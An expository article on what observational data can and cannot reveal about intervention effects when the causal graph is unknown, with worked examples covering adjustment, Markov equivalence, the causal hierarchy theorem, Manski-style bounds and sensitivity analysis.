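# What observational data can say about the effects of interventions when the causal graph is unknown

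## Observing a value and setting it: two different averages

Causal inference, a field shared by statistics, computer science and philosophy, studies what would happen to one quantity if somebody changed another. Experiments are the most reliable way to find out, but they are often unethical, too slow or too expensive. Researchers then often have only observational data, which are recorded without interfering with the system, such as hospital files, surveys and measurements of gene activity in ordinary cells. To draw causal conclusions from such data, they usually rely on a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright introduced this practice in the 1920s. If the graph is correct and all the common causes are measured, working out effects from observational data is routine. In many applications,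 though, nobody knows the graph. Specialists disagree about how much the data can still show in that case. At one extreme, some hold that the data show nothing without causal premises, and at the other, some hold that the data can reveal the whole graph if the noise has the right distribution.

The dispute makes sense only if we distinguish two averages. The first is the average outcome among cases where a variable happens to have some value. The second is the average outcome we would see if someone set the variable to that value in every case.

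### A drug that goes to the right patients

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, invented a population of patients in which a drug is associated with higher survival but lowers survival on average. Of the patients who took the drug, 74 percent survived, compared with 32 percent of those who did not. Yet only 25 percent would survive if a health official gave the drug to everyone, compared with 40 percent if the official withheld it from everyone.

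The sign flips because the records don't show which patients have a natural resistance to the disease. A quarter of the population has it. All resistant patients survive with the drug, compared with 70 percent without it. The drug kills everyone else, though 30 percent of them would survive untreated. Survival is therefore 0.25 if everyone takes the drug and 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40 if nobody does.

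The doctors cannot see resistance, but they can see hypertension, which in this population affects 95 percent of resistant patients and no one else. They prescribe the drug to 90 percent of patients with hypertension and 10 percent of those without it. They unknowingly steer the drug towards the people it helps, so the treated and untreated groups differ greatly in makeup.

| | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
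| Survival among patients who happened to be in this group | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Share of resistant patients in that group | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Survival if the whole population were in this group | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Share of resistant patients in the whole population | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The 74 percent survival among the treated is the share of resistant people among them. This figure is the right one to use when guessing whether a patient who took the drug lived, but not when deciding whether to give the drug to everyone.

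The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the two questions. X = 1 means taking the drug and Y = 1 means surviving. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.74 is the probability of survival given that X = 1 is observed, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.25 is the probability of survival if somebody sets X to 1 from outside. The *observational distribution* is the joint distribution of the measured variables when nobody interferes, and P(y | do(x)) is an *interventional distribution*.

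Whether an observed average can stand in for an interventional one depends on how the cases came to have their values, which the data table does not record. Maathuis and Nandy (2015) give an invented example in *A review of some recent advances in causal inference*. Of 1,500 released prisoners, 500 had taken part in a rehabilitation programme, and the police rearrested 20 percent of these within two years, against 50 percent of the others. If the prisoners had volunteered, the participants were probably more motivated to begin with, and 20 percent is a poor forecast of the rearrest rate under a compulsory programme. If researchers had instead rolled a die for each prisoner to decide who took part, the same table would give 20 percent as the forecast for a compulsory programme.

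### Models as equations that one can replace

The standard way to make "setting a variable" precise is the *structural causal model*. This is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything else. For the drug, write R for resistance, Z for hypertension, X for the drug and Y for survival:

R = noise
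Z = f(R, noise)
X = g(Z, noise)
Y = h(X, R, noise)

The equals signs work in one direction only, so changing Z can change X, but changing X does not change Z. The *causal graph* has an arrow to each variable from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation, which here gives R → Z → X → Y and R → Y. The graphs considered here have no cycles, so they are called *directed acyclic graphs*, or DAGs. A variable's direct causes are also called its "parents". Most of the information in a DAG is in its missing arrows. For example, the drug graph has no arrow from R to X because we assume that resistance influences prescriptions only through hypertension.

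An *intervention* replaces one equation and leaves the others alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The height of the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. If the knob is on high and someone holds the flame at low regardless of the gas, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays high. Someone who only noticed a low flame would instead conclude that the gas was low. Observing a value is evidence about both its causes and its effects, while setting it changes only its effects.

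Giving the drug to everyone means replacing the equation for X with X = 1, which deletes the arrow from Z to X. A randomised trial replaces the equation with a coin flip, which also deletes the arrow.

This definition assumes that setting X leaves the other equations unchanged. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note that this assumption can fail in real systems because giving a treatment may change how patients behave or how they report the outcome, which would change the equation for Y as well as the one for X. The predicted effect can then be wrong even if the graph of the undisturbed system was right.

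### From the graph to the effect

If the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes. For the drug:

P(r, z, x, y) = P(r) · P(z | r) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, r)

An intervention on X touches only the equation for X, so only the factor P(x | z) has to go. What is left, with x held at the chosen value, is the interventional distribution:

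P(r, z, y | do(x)) = P(r) · P(z | r) · P(y | x, r)

The same recipe works for any number of variables V₁, …, Vₚ. Writing paⱼ for the values of the direct causes of Vⱼ,

P(v₁, …, vₚ | do(x)) = ∏ P(vⱼ | paⱼ), the product running over every variable except X.

This is the *truncated factorisation*. The epidemiologist James Robins published it first, in 1986, and others later rediscovered it under different names. In the drug case, summing over z and r gives a survival rate of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25 when everybody takes the drug, as before.

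That calculation used R, which nobody measured. Fortunately the factorisation also leads to a formula that needs only the direct causes of X, and the doctors' files do contain those:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, pa) · P(pa), summing over the values pa of the direct causes of X.

If Y is a direct cause of X, setting X cannot alter Y, and P(y | do(x)) equals P(y). The only direct cause of the prescription is hypertension, which 23.75 percent of the population has. All treated patients with hypertension survive, as do 1.6 percent of treated patients without it. Weighting these rates by the population shares gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 = 0.25. Among untreated patients, 70 percent of those with hypertension and 30.7 percent of those without it survive, so the weighted average is 0.40. The formula recovers both interventional survival rates from recorded data.

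It is worth setting it next to the ordinary conditional probability, which one can write almost identically:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, pa) · P(pa | x)

The two averages differ only in their weights. To predict the effect of treating everyone, one weights patients with hypertension by their share of the population, 24 percent. The raw survival rate among the treated weights them by their share of the treated, 74 percent, which is higher because the doctors sought them out to treat.

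A set of variables is an *adjustment set* for the effect of X on Y if this kind of averaging over it gives the correct interventional distribution. The direct causes of X always form an adjustment set if all of them are measured and Y is not among them. If Y is a direct cause of X, the effect of X on Y is zero. Resistance is a *hidden common cause*, an unmeasured variable that influences two measured ones, here hypertension and survival. Adjusting for hypertension still works because resistance affects the prescription only through hypertension. If the doctors had also responded to some other, unrecorded sign of resistance, adjusting for hypertension would no longer give the right answer.

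### Regression coefficients and total effects

The *total effect* of X on Y is the change in the mean of Y when somebody sets X one unit higher, counting every route by which X influences Y. The drug's total effect is 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15, while the raw difference between treated and untreated is +0.42.

When all the equations are linear, there are two simple ways to compute it. One can multiply the coefficients along each directed path from X to Y and add up the products. Or one can regress Y on X together with the direct causes of X, and read off the coefficient of X. The temptation in practice is to regress Y on every variable available, in the belief that more controls are safer. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating High-Dimensional Intervention Effects from Observational Data*, show what can go wrong. Their problem was to find which genes of a bacterium one should knock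 down to change its output of vitamin B2, so they needed the effects of interventions. Their example has three candidate causes:

X₂ = noise
X₁ = 0.8X₂ + noise
X₃ = 0.8X₂ + noise
Y = −X₁ + 2X₂ − X₃ + noise

A regression of Y on all three variables gives coefficients of −1, 2 and −1. The variables have equal variances, so the coefficients can be compared fairly, and X₂ looks the most important. But raising X₂ by one unit also raises X₁ and X₃ by 0.8 each, and both of them lower Y. The total effect of X₂ is therefore 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4, the smallest of the three in absolute value. The regression coefficient of 2 measures the *direct effect*, which is how much Y changes when X₂ rises by one unit with X₁ and X₃ held fixed. Regression can also understate the importance of X₂. If the last equation is Y = X₁ + X₃ + noise, the regression coefficient of X₂ is 0, but its total effect is 1.6, the largest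 of the three.

Using fewer variables is no safer as a rule of thumb. Maathuis and Nandy have an example with a common cause W and an intermediate variable M:

W = noise
X = 2W + noise
M = 3X + noise
Y = 2M + W + noise

The total effect of X on Y is 3 × 2 = 6. With noise of variance 1 throughout, these are the coefficients of X in the four possible regressions:

| Variables in the regression of Y | Coefficient of X |
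|---|---|
| X | 6.4 |
| X, W | 6 |
| X, M | 0.4 |
| X, M, W | 0 |

The regression must include W, which influences both X and Y, but leave out M, because M carries the effect of X on Y and holding it fixed removes that effect. How well a regression predicts Y doesn't show whether it includes the right variables. The regression with all three variables predicts Y best, but it estimates an effect of zero.

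### What independences reveal about a graph

Everything so far took the graph for granted. Without it, the problem is to say which effects the data still settle, and the technical word for "settled" is *identified*. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in every model that fits the observational distribution and satisfies the assumptions one has made. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, writes this as follows. Let 𝓜 be the collection of models under consideration, P_M the observational distribution that model M generates, and τ(M) the value of the quantity in M. At a model M₀, the quantity is identified if

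{τ(M) : M in 𝓜, P_M = P_M₀} = {τ(M₀)}.

The definition does not involve sample size. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the observational distribution, but it cannot distinguish two models that generate the same distribution. The choice of the collection 𝓜 matters a great deal, because a researcher who rules out more models in advance will find more quantities identified. Much of the disagreement over unknown graphs is about which models one may rule out.

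The *Markov condition* is the main link between graphs and data. Under this condition, a variable is independent of everything that is not among its effects, given the values of its direct causes. In both a chain X → M → Y and a fork X ← M → Y, where M is a common cause, X and Y are associated, but the association disappears among cases with the same value of M.

A *collider* is a variable at which two arrows meet, as in X → M ← Y. It behaves the opposite way, since holding it fixed can create an association between causes that were independent. *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau 2025) uses the example of anxiety and body weight, supposing that both raise blood pressure and that the two are unrelated in the population at large. Among people with one particular high blood pressure, anxiety and weight are negatively associated. Someone in that group who is not anxious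 is more likely to be heavy, because something must account for their high blood pressure.

These patterns combine into a general rule for reading independences off a graph of any size. A path between two variables may follow arrows forwards or backwards. A set C of variables blocks a path if C contains one of the path's non-colliders, or if the path has a collider and C contains neither that collider nor any of its effects. If C blocks every path between two variables, the Markov condition implies that they are independent given C.

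The Markov condition lets us infer independences in the data from a graph. Inferring the graph from the data requires a further assumption, *faithfulness*, which says that the data show no independences beyond those the graph implies. Without it, effects might cancel. In the example with X₁, X₂ and X₃, if the coefficient 2 is changed to 1.6, the total effect of X₂ on Y is 1.6 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. X₂ and Y are then uncorrelated, although X₂ influences Y by three separate routes, and an analyst who relied on the missing correlation would conclude that there was no causal connection. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients are drawn at random from a smooth distribution. Wang and colleagues add that faithful distributions can lie arbitrarily close to unfaithful ones, which matters for finite samples.

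If anxiety and weight each correlate with blood pressure but not with each other, inferring that anxiety raises blood pressure requires assuming that the measured variables include every common cause of any two of them. Papineau points out that an unmeasured variable, social class, might cause both anxiety and high blood pressure, with neither causing the other, and the correlations would be the same.

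Even under all these assumptions, independences do not always identify a single graph. The causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences form an *equivalence class*. Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders among triples whose outer two variables are not linked. By this test, a → b → c, a ← b → c and a ← b ← c are all equivalent, while a → b ← c is the only graph in its class. Arrows can be reversed within a class because P(a) · P(b | a) and P(b) · P(a | b) both equal P(a, b), so the parameters of one graph determine the parameters of the other.

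A single diagram can summarise the whole class, with an arrow wherever every member has that arrow and a plain line wherever the direction varies. Verma and Pearl called it the completed pattern, and it is now called a *CPDAG* (completed partially directed acyclic graph). The CPDAG of the three equivalent graphs above is a — b — c. Arrows appear if we add stroke to Papineau's anxiety → blood pressure ← weight, linked only to blood pressure. The two arrows into blood pressure are fixed because they form a collider. The third must run from blood pressure to stroke, because reversing it would create new colliders at blood pressure, which the independences in the data would rule out. Every edge in this CPDAG is therefore an arrow, and the class contains just one graph.

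### Three graphs for one distribution

One small model is enough to show what all this means for effects. Take three variables, with independent Gaussian noises of mean 0 and variance 1:

X = noise
M = 0.75X + noise
Y = 0.8M + noise

The graph is the chain X → M → Y, and the total effect of X on Y is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The slope in a regression of Y on X alone is also 0.6, because X has no direct causes to adjust for.

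Now forget the equations and keep only the data. The variances of X, M and Y are 1, 1.5625 and 2. The covariance is 0.75 between X and M, 1.25 between M and Y, and 0.6 between X and Y. For Gaussian variables with mean 0, these six numbers are the entire observational distribution, and two further models reproduce every one of them:

| Graph | Equations (variance of each noise in brackets) | Mean of Y among cases with X = 1 | Mean of Y after setting X to 1 |
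|---|---|---|---|
| X → M → Y | X = noise (1); M = 0.75X + noise (1); Y = 0.8M + noise (1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| X ← M → Y | M = noise (1.5625); X = 0.48M + noise (0.64); Y = 0.8M + noise (1) | 0.6 | 0 |
| X ← M ← Y | Y = noise (2); M = 0.625Y + noise (0.78125); X = 0.48M + noise (0.64) | 0.6 | 0 |

In the two graphs where M causes X, setting X from outside cuts the arrow from M to X and leaves M and Y unchanged. The adjustment formula gives the same result, because M is the direct cause of X in both graphs and the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and M is 0. The regressions give the same numbers whichever graph is true, but the graph determines which regression to run.

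The CPDAG is X — M — Y, and the effect of X on Y is not identified. It is 0.6 or 0, depending on which graph is correct. If it is 0, spending money to raise X will not raise Y.

The collider X → M ← Y does not fit, because it implies that X and Y are independent and their correlation is 0.42. A graph with arrows between all three pairs can fit. With X → Y, X → M and Y → M, the equations Y = 0.6X + noise and M = 0.46X + 0.49Y + noise (coefficients rounded, with suitable noise variances) give the same six numbers. But in that graph X and Y are independent given M only because the association along their direct link exactly cancels the one created by conditioning on the collider M. Faithfulness rules out this graph and every other graph that links all three pairs. In the table, only the chain has equal noise variances, so a researcher with good reason to add the assumption of equal variances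 could pick it out. The data provide no such reason, and as Ni notes, changing a variable's units can destroy the equality.

The same ambiguity arises without Gaussian noise or linear relationships. Bareinboim and colleagues, who prove that observational data never determine every effect without causal assumptions, give a version with yes-or-no variables. In the first model, X is a fair coin, M copies X with error probability a, and Y copies M with error probability b. In the second, Y is the fair coin, M copies Y with error probability b, and X copies M with error probability a. Both models give the same probability to every combination of values. If a and b are both 0.1, Y is 1 in 82 percent of the cases where X is 1, in either model. But setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.82 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

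## The view that data without causal premises never fix an effect

Three models fitted the same six numbers for X, M and Y but made different predictions about whether raising X would have any effect. Some philosophers and statisticians think this is the normal situation, and that no amount of observational data can resolve it. In 1989 the philosopher Nancy Cartwright summarized the view as "no causes in, no causes out", meaning that a causal conclusion requires a causal premise.

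Pearl has stated much the same principle. A Center for Global Development post about the effects of microcredit quotes him: "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption", one that observational studies cannot test. His reason is that a probability distribution describes a system under the conditions that held, and contains no information about how the distribution would change if someone altered them. The analyst has to supply that information by assuming that certain relationships would stay the same.

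### Cartwright's case and Glymour's reply

Cartwright accepts that causes exist and that people can find them. *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (Cartwright 1994, first published in 1989) argues that things have capacities (roughly, stable powers to bring about effects) and that the methods of modern science make no sense otherwise. Probabilities can measure capacities, but only if certain assumptions hold. In *Modularity*, Cartwright calls some systems "epistemically convenient", meaning that an investigator can discover their causal laws by seeing which factors vary together. Even for these systems, her proof that the method works starts from premises about causal laws, for example that if q causes r, then r does not cause q.

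Cartwright's main targets were the philosopher Clark Glymour and his collaborators, who wrote programs that search for causal models that fit a table of correlations. Their 1987 book *Discovering Causal Structure* recommended models that imply the observed pattern whatever the strengths of the effects over models in which effects must cancel exactly to produce it. This preference was a forerunner of faithfulness. In *Rabbit Hunting* (1999), Glymour answers a decade of her criticism and quotes much of it.

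One of their disputes was over an experiment in Texas and Georgia. Officials gave randomly chosen, newly released prisoners monthly payments for six months through the state unemployment commissions. A year later, those who got the money had been rearrested at the same rate as those who didn't. The project leaders nevertheless concluded that payments reduce crime. They supposed that the payments had discouraged people from working and that unemployment leads to crime. Since crime had not gone up, they reasoned, the money must also have had a benefit that exactly offset this harm.

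Glymour's group thought it much more likely that the payments had no influence. Cartwright replied that the answer depends on whether unemployment causes reoffending, and that the only way to know is to look. If it does, the money must have helped, and if it doesn't, the money was irrelevant. Both sides accepted that randomisation had settled the total effect, which was zero. They disagreed about the separate routes from money to crime. The same figures support opposite conclusions about those routes, depending on a causal premise that the experiment did not test.

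Cartwright later attacked the Markov condition itself. In her example, a factory's process for making a chemical works at random on 80 percent of the days it runs, and the factory emits a pollutant whenever the process works. The factory is the common cause of the chemical and the pollutant. If the Markov condition held, the two would be independent given that the factory ran, and both would occur on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of those days. But they occur together on 80 percent. An analyst who trusted the condition would wrongly conclude that the factory does not cause both. Cartwright concludes that the Markov condition is a substantive claim about how causes operate, and that nothing in the concept of a cause guarantees it.

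Glymour answers that this factory does not exist. He challenges the reader to build a system without feedback that violates the Markov condition once all the causes are taken into account, and predicts that hammers, light bulbs and household chemicals will not produce one. Apparent violations usually come from something the investigator left out or lumped together. In the factory, recording whether the process worked that day would restore the independence. He compares the condition to the proposition that rabbits have no opposable thumbs. Logic does not guarantee it, and there could be a freak exception, but a hunter can rely on it.

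He also argues that experiments would fail Cartwright's standard along with observational studies. If we take seriously the possibility that a hidden cause exactly cancels an association, no observational study can show anything, because we can always postulate such a cause. A randomised trial could not show that a treatment has no effect either, since in social experiments the treated group almost always differs from the control group in something besides the treatment.

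Then he lists five successes. In one, his group used 45 observations of marsh grass in the Cape Fear estuary and concluded that acidity was the only one of 14 measured variables that directly influenced the grass's growth. The biologist who collected the data believed that salt mattered too. Glymour's group later obtained the biologist's thesis, which described a greenhouse experiment where acidity affected growth and salt had no effect once acidity was fixed. That is a good result, but Glymour chose the five cases himself and gives no count of failures. He does say that on many social data sets, including the data behind *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on intelligence and class, the programs report that nothing can be inferred.

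Glymour wins several of these exchanges, but he doesn't refute the slogan, because his programs need premises. They assume the Markov condition and the absence of exact cancellation, plus whatever the user enters about time order and hidden causes. Pearl's *Causality* takes a similar position, treating an arrow as inferred if it appears in every model that fits the data under general assumptions of this kind. The two camps disagree about whether such broad premises are good enough. Cartwright wants premises about the case in hand, tested separately, while Glymour accepts premises that he thinks hold almost everywhere.

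### The causal hierarchy theorem

Two decades later, Bareinboim and colleagues proved a formal version of the slogan. They follow Pearl in sorting questions about a system into observational, interventional and counterfactual layers. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a particular case if things had gone differently, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug. A fully specified structural causal model determines the answers to all three kinds of question.

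For a given model, a layer *collapses* to a lower one if every other model that matches the given model on the lower layer also matches it on the higher one. If the interventional layer collapsed to the observational one, a researcher could fit any model to the observational distribution and read off the correct effects, even if the model was wrong. The *causal hierarchy theorem* is that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of having a collapse.

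That "almost" is needed only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals. The step from observation to intervention has no exceptions, because every model of two or more variables shares its observational distribution with another model that predicts a different result for at least one intervention.

Any observational distribution can come from a causal model in which no measured variable influences another. The distribution can be written as a table that lists each combination of values and its probability. Suppose a single hidden variable picks a row at random, with those probabilities, and every measured variable takes its value from that row. This model produces the same distribution, but setting one measured variable doesn't change the others.

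In the twin model of the drug example, a single random draw determines each patient's hypertension, treatment and survival together. In the records, 21.5 percent of the population took the drug and survived, and 22.7 percent survived without it, for a total of 44.2 percent. In the twin, the same 44.2 percent would survive whether the health official treated everybody or nobody. In the original model, 25 percent would survive if everybody were treated and 40 percent if nobody were. The same records could therefore have come from a drug that lowers survival by 15 percentage points or from one that has no effect.

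If the true model contains no effects, the twin must contain one. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with two variables, treatment X and recovery Y, which are two unrelated fair coins in the true model. The twin has two hidden fair coins. X is 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. Y equals the first coin, except that Y is also 1 when X is 1, the first coin is 0 and the second is 1. Without intervention this exception never occurs, because X is 1 only when the coins match, so X and Y still look like two unrelated coins. But if X is set to 1 in every case, the exception applies a quarter of the time, and the recovery rate rises from a half to three quarters.

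Glymour would reject the coin model because X and Y are connected in it but independent in the data, which violates faithfulness. That objection does not apply to the ticket model of the drug, because hypertension, treatment and survival are all associated with one another in the records, however one splits the patients.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) quantifies what even unlimited observational data leave out in one family of models with n variables. The answers to all the observational questions can have a description of constant length, while the answers to the interventional questions need a number of bits that grows in proportion to n². A more flexible learning method doesn't close this gap. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for any structural causal model, some causal model built from neural networks reproduces all its observational, interventional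 and counterfactual distributions. It also proves that the hierarchy theorem still applies. Training on observational data finds a network with the right observational distribution, but many such networks have the wrong effects.

In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) argue that assumptions sufficient for causal inference are unverifiable in principle, which is close to Pearl's sentence about assumptions that observational studies cannot test. They call a hypothesis statistically verifiable, roughly, if some procedure with a controlled error rate would eventually confirm it whenever it is true. Their formal result is narrower than their conclusion. It shows that no assumption strong enough to license inference from experiments to counterfactuals in general is verifiable in this sense, even when the time order of the variables is known.

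Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote that the theorem is not a general impossibility result for causal inference. It applies when the collection of candidate models is unrestricted, and knowing the causal graph is one way to restrict it. They add that "arguably mild" assumptions such as faithfulness often make it possible to discover fragments of the graph itself. Ibeling and Icard give a more extreme case, in which observational data determine every model in the class if there are no hidden common causes, all relationships are linear and the noise is not Gaussian. The theorem also leaves open how much the twins can differ, which matters a great deal in practice.

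### How far one hidden cause can move an effect

These constructions rely mainly on hidden common causes, which occur often in practice. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (Sood and Shah, 2026) gives the example of insulin, which can appear to raise blood sugar in pooled records because the type of diabetes influences both the dose and the response to it.

Two variables are enough to calculate how much a hidden cause can do. Suppose X and Y are normally distributed, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. That one number is all the data can contribute. If X causes Y and nothing else connects them, the effect of X on Y is 0.5. Now add a hidden cause H, also with variance 1, whose correlation with X is a:

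X = aH + noise
Y = bX + cH + noise

The noises are independent of H and of each other, and b is the effect of X on Y. The covariance of X and Y is b + ac, and it has to equal 0.5. The variance of Y has to equal 1. If s is the variance of the noise in Y, this means

b² + c² + 2abc + s = 1,

which one can rearrange as

(b + ac)² + c²(1 − a²) + s = 1.

The first term is 0.5² = 0.25, and s cannot be negative, so c²(1 − a²) is at most 0.75. Substituting c = (0.5 − b)/a gives

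(b − 0.5)² ≤ 0.75a² / (1 − a²).

Every b that satisfies this inequality belongs to some model with exactly the observed correlation.

| Correlation a between the hidden cause and X | Effects b compatible with the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 only |
| 0.3 | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.7 | −0.35 to 1.35 |
| 0.9 | −1.29 to 2.29 |

As a approaches 1, the interval grows without limit, so if nobody can bound a, the effect can be any number. The same holds with several hidden causes, because in a linear model one can merge them into the single combination that best predicts X.

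An effect of zero first becomes possible in the row for a = 0.5. At the zero end of the interval, Y equals H and X has no influence on Y. At the other end, Y = X − H, the effect is 1, and the hidden cause hides half of the effect. In general, a hidden cause can fully explain a correlation only if its own correlation with X is at least as strong. Dismissing a correlation of 0.5 this way therefore requires assuming a fairly strong hidden cause, while a weak one would be enough for a correlation of 0.1.

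### What holds under every graph

The effect in that example could be any number partly because Y could be any number. When the outcome is yes or no, the data rule out some values of the effect, whatever the causal graph. Around 1990, Robins and the economist Charles Manski worked out how much of the range the data exclude.

Twenty-nine percent of the population took the drug, and 21.5 percent of the population took it and survived. If the official had ordered everybody to take it, those 21.5 percent would still have survived, since nothing would have changed for them. How the other 71 percent would have fared on the drug is unknown. If they had all died, survival would be 0.215, and if they had all survived, it would be 0.215 + 0.71 = 0.925. By the same reasoning, if the official had withheld the drug from everybody, survival would be between 0.227, the share of the population who went without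 it and survived, and 0.227 + 0.29 = 0.517.

| | Lowest possible | Highest possible | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival if all are treated | 0.215 | 0.925 | 0.25 |
| Survival if none are treated | 0.227 | 0.517 | 0.40 |
| Difference | −0.302 | 0.698 | −0.15 |

The general formula, for any value x of X, is

P(y, x) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(y, x) + 1 − P(x).

The width of this interval is 1 − P(x), the share of cases in which X did not have the value x. If 95 percent of patients had taken the drug, the records would confine survival under universal treatment to a range of five points, and survival without the drug to a range of 95 points. The interval for the difference between treating everyone and treating no one has the sum of the two widths, P(X = 0) + P(X = 1) = 1. Before seeing any data, the difference could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data always cut the range exactly in half.

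The interval for the difference also always contains zero. Its lower end is negative unless every treated patient survived and every untreated patient died, in which case it is zero. Its upper end is positive unless the reverse happened, in which case it is zero. So for a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, observational data alone never settle whether the treatment helps on average. Recording more about the patients doesn't change this. Computing the bounds separately for patients with and without hypertension and averaging the results gives the original interval.

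Researchers call these the *no-assumption bounds*, and the name is nearly accurate. The bounds do not depend on a graph, but they do assume that patients who took the drug on their doctor's advice would have fared the same if the official had ordered it. This is a version of the assumption that Wang and colleagues questioned, and Cartwright could fairly point out that even these bounds rest on a small causal premise.

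### Limiting the hidden causes

Few people believe the models at the ends of these intervals. In the model that gives −0.302, every patient who didn't take the drug would have died if they had, and every patient who took it would have survived without it. *Sensitivity analysis* is a middle ground between assuming no hidden causes and allowing any. The analyst assumes that the hidden causes are no stronger than some limit, computes the interval of possible effects, and then loosens the limit to see when the conclusion no longer holds. The table of values for a was a small example of this.

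Jerome Cornfield and colleagues reasoned this way about smoking and lung cancer in 1959, and there are now dozens of such methods. Going by the overview in *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025), they differ mainly in what they limit. Some limit how much hidden causes can change the chance of treatment, and others limit how much outcomes would differ between the treated and untreated groups if both had the same treatment. Another approach limits the share of the population in which hidden causes operate.

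Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, develops the last idea for models with discrete variables. The analyst allows an assumption to fail for up to a share θ of the population, so θ = 0 gives the original analysis and θ = 1 drops the assumption. For each θ in between, Duarte's method solves an optimisation problem to find the narrowest interval for the effect that is compatible with the data. The *robustness value* is the smallest θ at which the sign of the effect is no longer settled.

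An analyst of the drug records who assumed no hidden causes and ignored hypertension would report the raw difference of +0.42. Now suppose 18 percent of the population would survive with or without the drug, and the doctors happened to give it to all of them. Among the other treated patients, 32 percent survived, the same rate as among the untreated. The drug then has no average effect in any group, so hidden causes in 18 percent of the population are enough to account for the whole difference.

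That figure depends on which people the hidden causes affect. An earlier method, by Bonvini and Kennedy, adds the assumption that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, membership of the affected group is unrelated to treatment and outcome. The affected group's records then look like everyone else's. Its effect could be as low as −0.302, while the rest of the population has an effect of +0.42, so the affected group would have to make up about 58 percent of the population before the average could reach zero. Duarte's main improvement here is to drop that assumption, which made computation easier but in this case would make the finding look three times as robust as it is.

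The limit θ is a causal premise, and it can be wrong. With θ = 0.1, every effect compatible with the drug records is positive, yet the true effect is −0.15. A researcher who was sure that hidden causes affect at most a tenth of patients would recommend a drug that lowers survival. The researcher could not discover this mistake from the records, because they are compatible with every value of θ from 0 to 1.

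Jun and Zincenko (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, limit the number of hidden types of people instead. They argue that economists can more easily debate whether a workforce contains two or three kinds of worker than debate an abstract parameter. They assume that outcomes within each type follow a bell curve, so the treated group's outcomes are a mixture of bell curves, and so are the untreated group's. Statistical methods can separate the curves in each group, but they cannot match each treated curve to the untreated curve for the same type of person.

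Jun and Zincenko applied this to data on a job training programme that Robert LaLonde made famous in 1986. A standard regression with no hidden types gives an effect of training on earnings of about 0.07. Their data are consistent with two, three or four types. With two types, there are only two ways to pair up the curves, and the effect is either 0.28 or 0.56. With three or more, the answer widens to a version of Manski's bounds, so adding a single unobserved type of worker leaves almost no answer. The method does at least show how many types it takes for the conclusion to fail, but it relies heavily on the assumption of bell curves.

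Chang, Miles and colleagues (2026) show how much the limit matters in an ordinary medical study in *Exploiting independence constraints for efficient estimation of bounds on causal effects*. They reanalysed the records of 299 heart failure patients in Pakistan, 93 of whom had hearts that pumped out an unusually small share of their blood with each beat. They asked how much this condition raised the probability of dying from heart failure. Their sensitivity parameter γ compares patients who had the condition with otherwise similar patients who did not. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' odds of dying if both had had the condition, and γ is assumed to be the same if neither had. When γ = 0, there are no hidden differences between the groups.

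| γ | Estimated increase in the probability of death | Estimate using independences among the recorded characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| −2 | 0.094 | 0.095 |
| 0 | 0.260 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.473 |
| 4 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

The estimate stays positive throughout, and the outer values of γ are extreme, since γ = 4 means the odds differ by a factor of about 55. Even so, the estimated effect at γ = −2 is only about a third of its size at γ = 0. Sampling error also adds uncertainty. The standard error of the 0.260 estimate is about 0.16, so even if we assume no hidden causes, a sample this small cannot rule out an effect of zero.

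## The view that patterns of independence fix some effects

A sensitivity analysis depends on a premise about one study, such as how strong its hidden causes could be. In the early 1990s Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, three philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, developed an alternative that needs only general premises. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, they assume that the Markov condition and faithfulness hold for whatever process produced the data, and then work out which causal graphs could have produced the independences they find. Verma and Pearl reached similar ideas at about the same time. Their 1990 paper also covers what they call embedded models, in which the researcher has measured only some of the variables.

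In *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) describe a procedure in which the analyst reports an effect if the two premises are enough to identify it, and "no conclusion" otherwise. Most familiar statistical procedures never return "no conclusion". Two associated variables with nothing else measured always lead to that result, since either could cause the other. If the two variables are independent, faithfulness rules out an effect in either direction, even if hidden common causes are possible.

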